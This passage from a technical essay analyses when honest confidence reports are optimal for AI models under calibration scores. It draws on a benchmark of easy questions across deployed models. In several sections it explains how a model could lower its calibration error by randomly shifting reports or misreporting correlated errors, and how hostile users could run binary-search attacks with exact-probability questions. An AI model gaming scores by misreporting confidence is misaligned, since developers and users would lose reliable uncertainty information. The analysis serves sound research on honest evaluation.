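An actual attack can achieve a fair part of this. If the adversary runs the binary search in its own rounds, about half of the hostile events end up below the final threshold. All of these events happen, so each outcome exceeds its forecast by about 1/2. This adds about m/4 to the error, or 25 for 100 hostile rounds. Attacks that don't adapt are much weaker, so how well hostile users adapt can matter more than how many there are. If the adversary fixes the probabilities of 100 independent hostile events before the first outcome, their errors mostly cancel and add only about 6 on average.

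The bound also implies that honesty stays close to optimal when there are few hostile rounds. Every strategy's subsampled error is at least of order √V, where V is the total variance of the outcomes, and this lower limit holds in hostile rounds too. Apart from logarithmic terms, honesty therefore keeps roughly its smoothed guarantee as long as m, the number of hostile rounds, is at most of order √V. This is a strict limit for a model that is usually right, because its outcomes have little variance. If each of 10,000 ordinary answers has a 98% chance of being right, V is 196, so m reaches √V with 14 hostile rounds.

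Rounding the reports removes the dependence on m. By the earlier argument about finite lists, a forecaster who reports whole percentages has an expected error of at most 213 over 10,000 forecasts, even if every round is hostile.

### Easy questions for strong models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably 18 deployed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

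The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get every answer right if it answered each of the four variants in a family four times. On this stricter measure, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models got it wrong at least once, so these questions aren't a sample of what users ask. In effect, they acted as hostile users of those earlier models. But 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers couldn't adapt the questions to those 16.

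The two scores together show that when one of these models gets a question wrong, it often gets it wrong again. If failures were independent across all answers, models with these single-try scores would get all 16 answers right about 60% of the time. If a model always got the same result on the same question, and results were independent only between questions, the figure would be about 88%. The actual figure is 86%, close to the second. When GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, three more tries also fail about 95% of the time. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the figure is about 68%.

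Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter test comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest comes from questions it got right only sometimes.

Neither half is outcome noise, since the number of mugs in a picture doesn't vary. More reasoning improves the results, which couldn't happen if the right answers depended on chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter test rises from 55.1% with low reasoning effort to 97.5% with high effort on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. People can usually see the answers to the visual questions, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

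The consistent failures are mistakes about something already settled. The occasional failures come largely from the model itself, which normally picks each word at random from a distribution it has computed.

### Why sampling is not a perturbation

This sampling makes an assistant's answers noisy, but Qiao and Zhao's theorem needs a different kind of noise. In the smoothed setting, the random draw changes how likely the event is, just as a radar image carries information about the rain.

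Suppose instead that the chance of rain is exactly 50% every day, and that sampling leads an assistant to forecast 48.2% on some days and 51.8% on others. It still rains on half of the days with a forecast of 51.8%, because sampling doesn't affect the weather.

In the binary-search environment, a forecaster would score better by shifting each honest report at random by up to 0.005. This would reduce the expected subsampled step calibration error over 10,000 events from about 1,250 to a few dozen, much as shifting the probabilities does. But the shifted reports aren't truthful, so this is another case in which dishonesty improves the score.

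Sampling creates outcome noise if a model has to predict its own success before it answers. A model that solves a puzzle on five tries out of six should then give a confidence of 83%. Once it has written an answer, its confidence has to be about that particular answer to be honest.

Random reasoning can also reveal information, for example when one attempt checks a step that another skips. The model's belief would then vary in a way that tracks the truth, as it does with a radar image. But the smoothed theorem would apply only if those beliefs were spread out, which random wording doesn't guarantee.

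Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models made mistakes on simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 cases, the model derived the right result and then wrote a different final answer. Incentives can't fully explain these reporting errors, and theorems about honesty assume that a forecaster reports the probability it means to report.

### Spread-out beliefs and round numbers

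Gemini 4 Carbon, a deployed assistant, answered each question four times. All four answers were right on 94% of the questions, and all four were wrong on 3%. If the model could accurately estimate its success rate on each question, its honest confidence would be close to 100% on most of them.

The smoothed setting allows 90% of the probabilities to be above 99.9% only if c is at most about 0.0011. A c that small weakens the guarantee only slightly, since the factor √ln(1/c) is then 2.6, compared with 2.1 for c = 0.01. Exact certainty is a bigger problem, because no value of c allows it.

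Kelly and colleagues didn't ask the models for probabilities. The smaller model that Damani and colleagues trained only on correctness almost always stated high confidence, so stated confidence levels do bunch together. It isn't known how strongly current assistants favour round numbers such as 80% and 90%.

Rounded forecasts also violate the smoothed assumption, but they leave an adversary fewer thresholds to exploit. For 10,000 forecasts, the finite-list argument gives these limits on the expected step calibration error of a forecaster who rounds its honest belief.

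| Reports in steps of | Error from chance, at most | Error from rounding, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 163 | 50 | 213 |
| 5 percentage points | 137 | 250 | 387 |
| 10 percentage points | 124 | 500 | 624 |

Steps of 5 or 10 points therefore reduce accuracy more than they improve protection. A developer worried about hostile questions would do better to ask for whole percentages.

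Models also express confidence in words. An AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. These differences don't show which models are more honest about their uncertainty, because Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedging in right answers. If a model hedges equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, its users can't use the hedging to judge whether an answer is right.

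### Errors that recur

The guarantees for sequences assume that honest reports use all earlier outcomes. An assistant that starts each conversation from scratch doesn't have those outcomes, so its case is closer to a fixed test set. Hartline and colleagues' exact guarantee for that setting requires the items to be independent.

Kelly and colleagues found fairly weak dependence between a single model's results on close variants of a question. For the top 12 models, the correlation between results in the same family of variants was 0.09 to 0.20. Gemini 4 Carbon passed the stricter test 80.5% of the time, and would have passed 77.4% of the time if its results on the four variants had been independent. With correlations of this size, 544 questions give about as much information about a model's average accuracy as 340 to 428 independent questions would.

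The incentive to misreport depends on whether the model treats its errors as related, which the test didn't measure. A well-informed model would treat close variants as related. That would give it some incentive to misreport, though less than in the earlier example, where every pair of 1,000 coins had a correlation of 0.1.

Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest of the four variants accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on random variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model used as a grader or jury member is therefore a less independent check than it seems.

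### Users who adapt

No one has established what share of a deployed assistant's users are hostile, or how well those users adapt. Kelly and colleagues sent every question separately, so nobody could build on an earlier answer. Most hostile users presumably want forbidden information and don't care about a calibration score.

A user can run the binary search against an assistant by writing exact probabilities into the questions, even though few natural events have such exact probabilities. For example, the user could say that a computer is about to draw a random whole number from 1 to 10³⁵, and ask for the chance that it will be no larger than a given 35-digit number. The honest answer is an exact fraction, and numbers of this length are enough for 100 rounds of the search.

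The attack also requires the developer to include these draws in the record it scores, which the developer can avoid by using only its own questions. The attack fails if the assistant answers in whole percentages and the probabilities are all within 0.001 of 1/2, because every answer is then 50%.

Users can make a model fail without knowing exact probabilities. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition has changed. The change can make the riddle easier for a person, but a method that relies on the usual form will fail.

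### Answers that change events, and answers nobody checks

An assistant's confidence can't change the number of mugs in a picture, but it could change whether a student passes an exam, if the student stops studying after reading that the chance is 90%. The resulting distortion under the Brier score is small if users respond only weakly, but how strongly they respond is not established. A developer could learn something about the strength of the response by showing the forecast to a random half of users and comparing the two groups' outcomes.

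Even the Brier score can fail to reward honesty when outcomes are missing. Suppose an assistant honestly states 70% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 700 are right. Users report half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. The developer then has a record of 150 wrong answers and 70 right ones, so a stated confidence of about 32% would have scored best. Training on this record would teach the assistant to understate its confidence.

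Benchmarks avoid this problem because they come with an answer key. Kelly and colleagues graded all 58,752 responses with an AI judge, and an audit found that only about 3% of those the judge marked wrong might be right. Nobody checks all of a deployed assistant's answers this way, but random audits would be enough. If a developer checks a random 1% of a million answers, the Brier score again rewards honesty on those 10,000. If the developer checks low-confidence answers more often, it has to divide each penalty by the probability that the answer would be checked. Otherwise the assistant could lower its expected penalty by overstating its confidence.

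The table lists what each guarantee assumes and how well the evidence supports the assumption for an assistant like this one. All of the guarantees also require that the choice of answers to check doesn't depend on whether they are right. Random audits ensure this, but user feedback may not.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence for a deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports don't influence events | Honesty is exactly optimal under the Brier score | Strong for factual questions, not established for advice |
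| Reports don't influence events, and the forecaster knows each probability given all earlier outcomes | Honesty is optimal to within a constant factor under SSCE | Weak, since separate conversations don't normally share outcomes |
| The same, with at least 40,000 forecasts | Lying gains almost nothing under the measure of Gokul and colleagues (with α = 1/4) | Enough answers, but the same weakness |
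| Test items are independent | Honesty is exactly optimal under the averaged two-bin error | Only roughly true, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between close variants |
| Probabilities are spread out | Honesty is close to optimal under subsampled step calibration, which also protects people who act on exact forecasts | Doubtful, since success rates on easy questions bunch near 0% and 100% |
| Probabilities are spread out except in at most about √V hostile rounds | Roughly the same, by the derivation above | Number and adaptiveness of hostile users not established |
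| Reports are whole percentages | Honest step calibration error of at most 213 over 10,000 forecasts, however many are hostile | A developer can enforce this |
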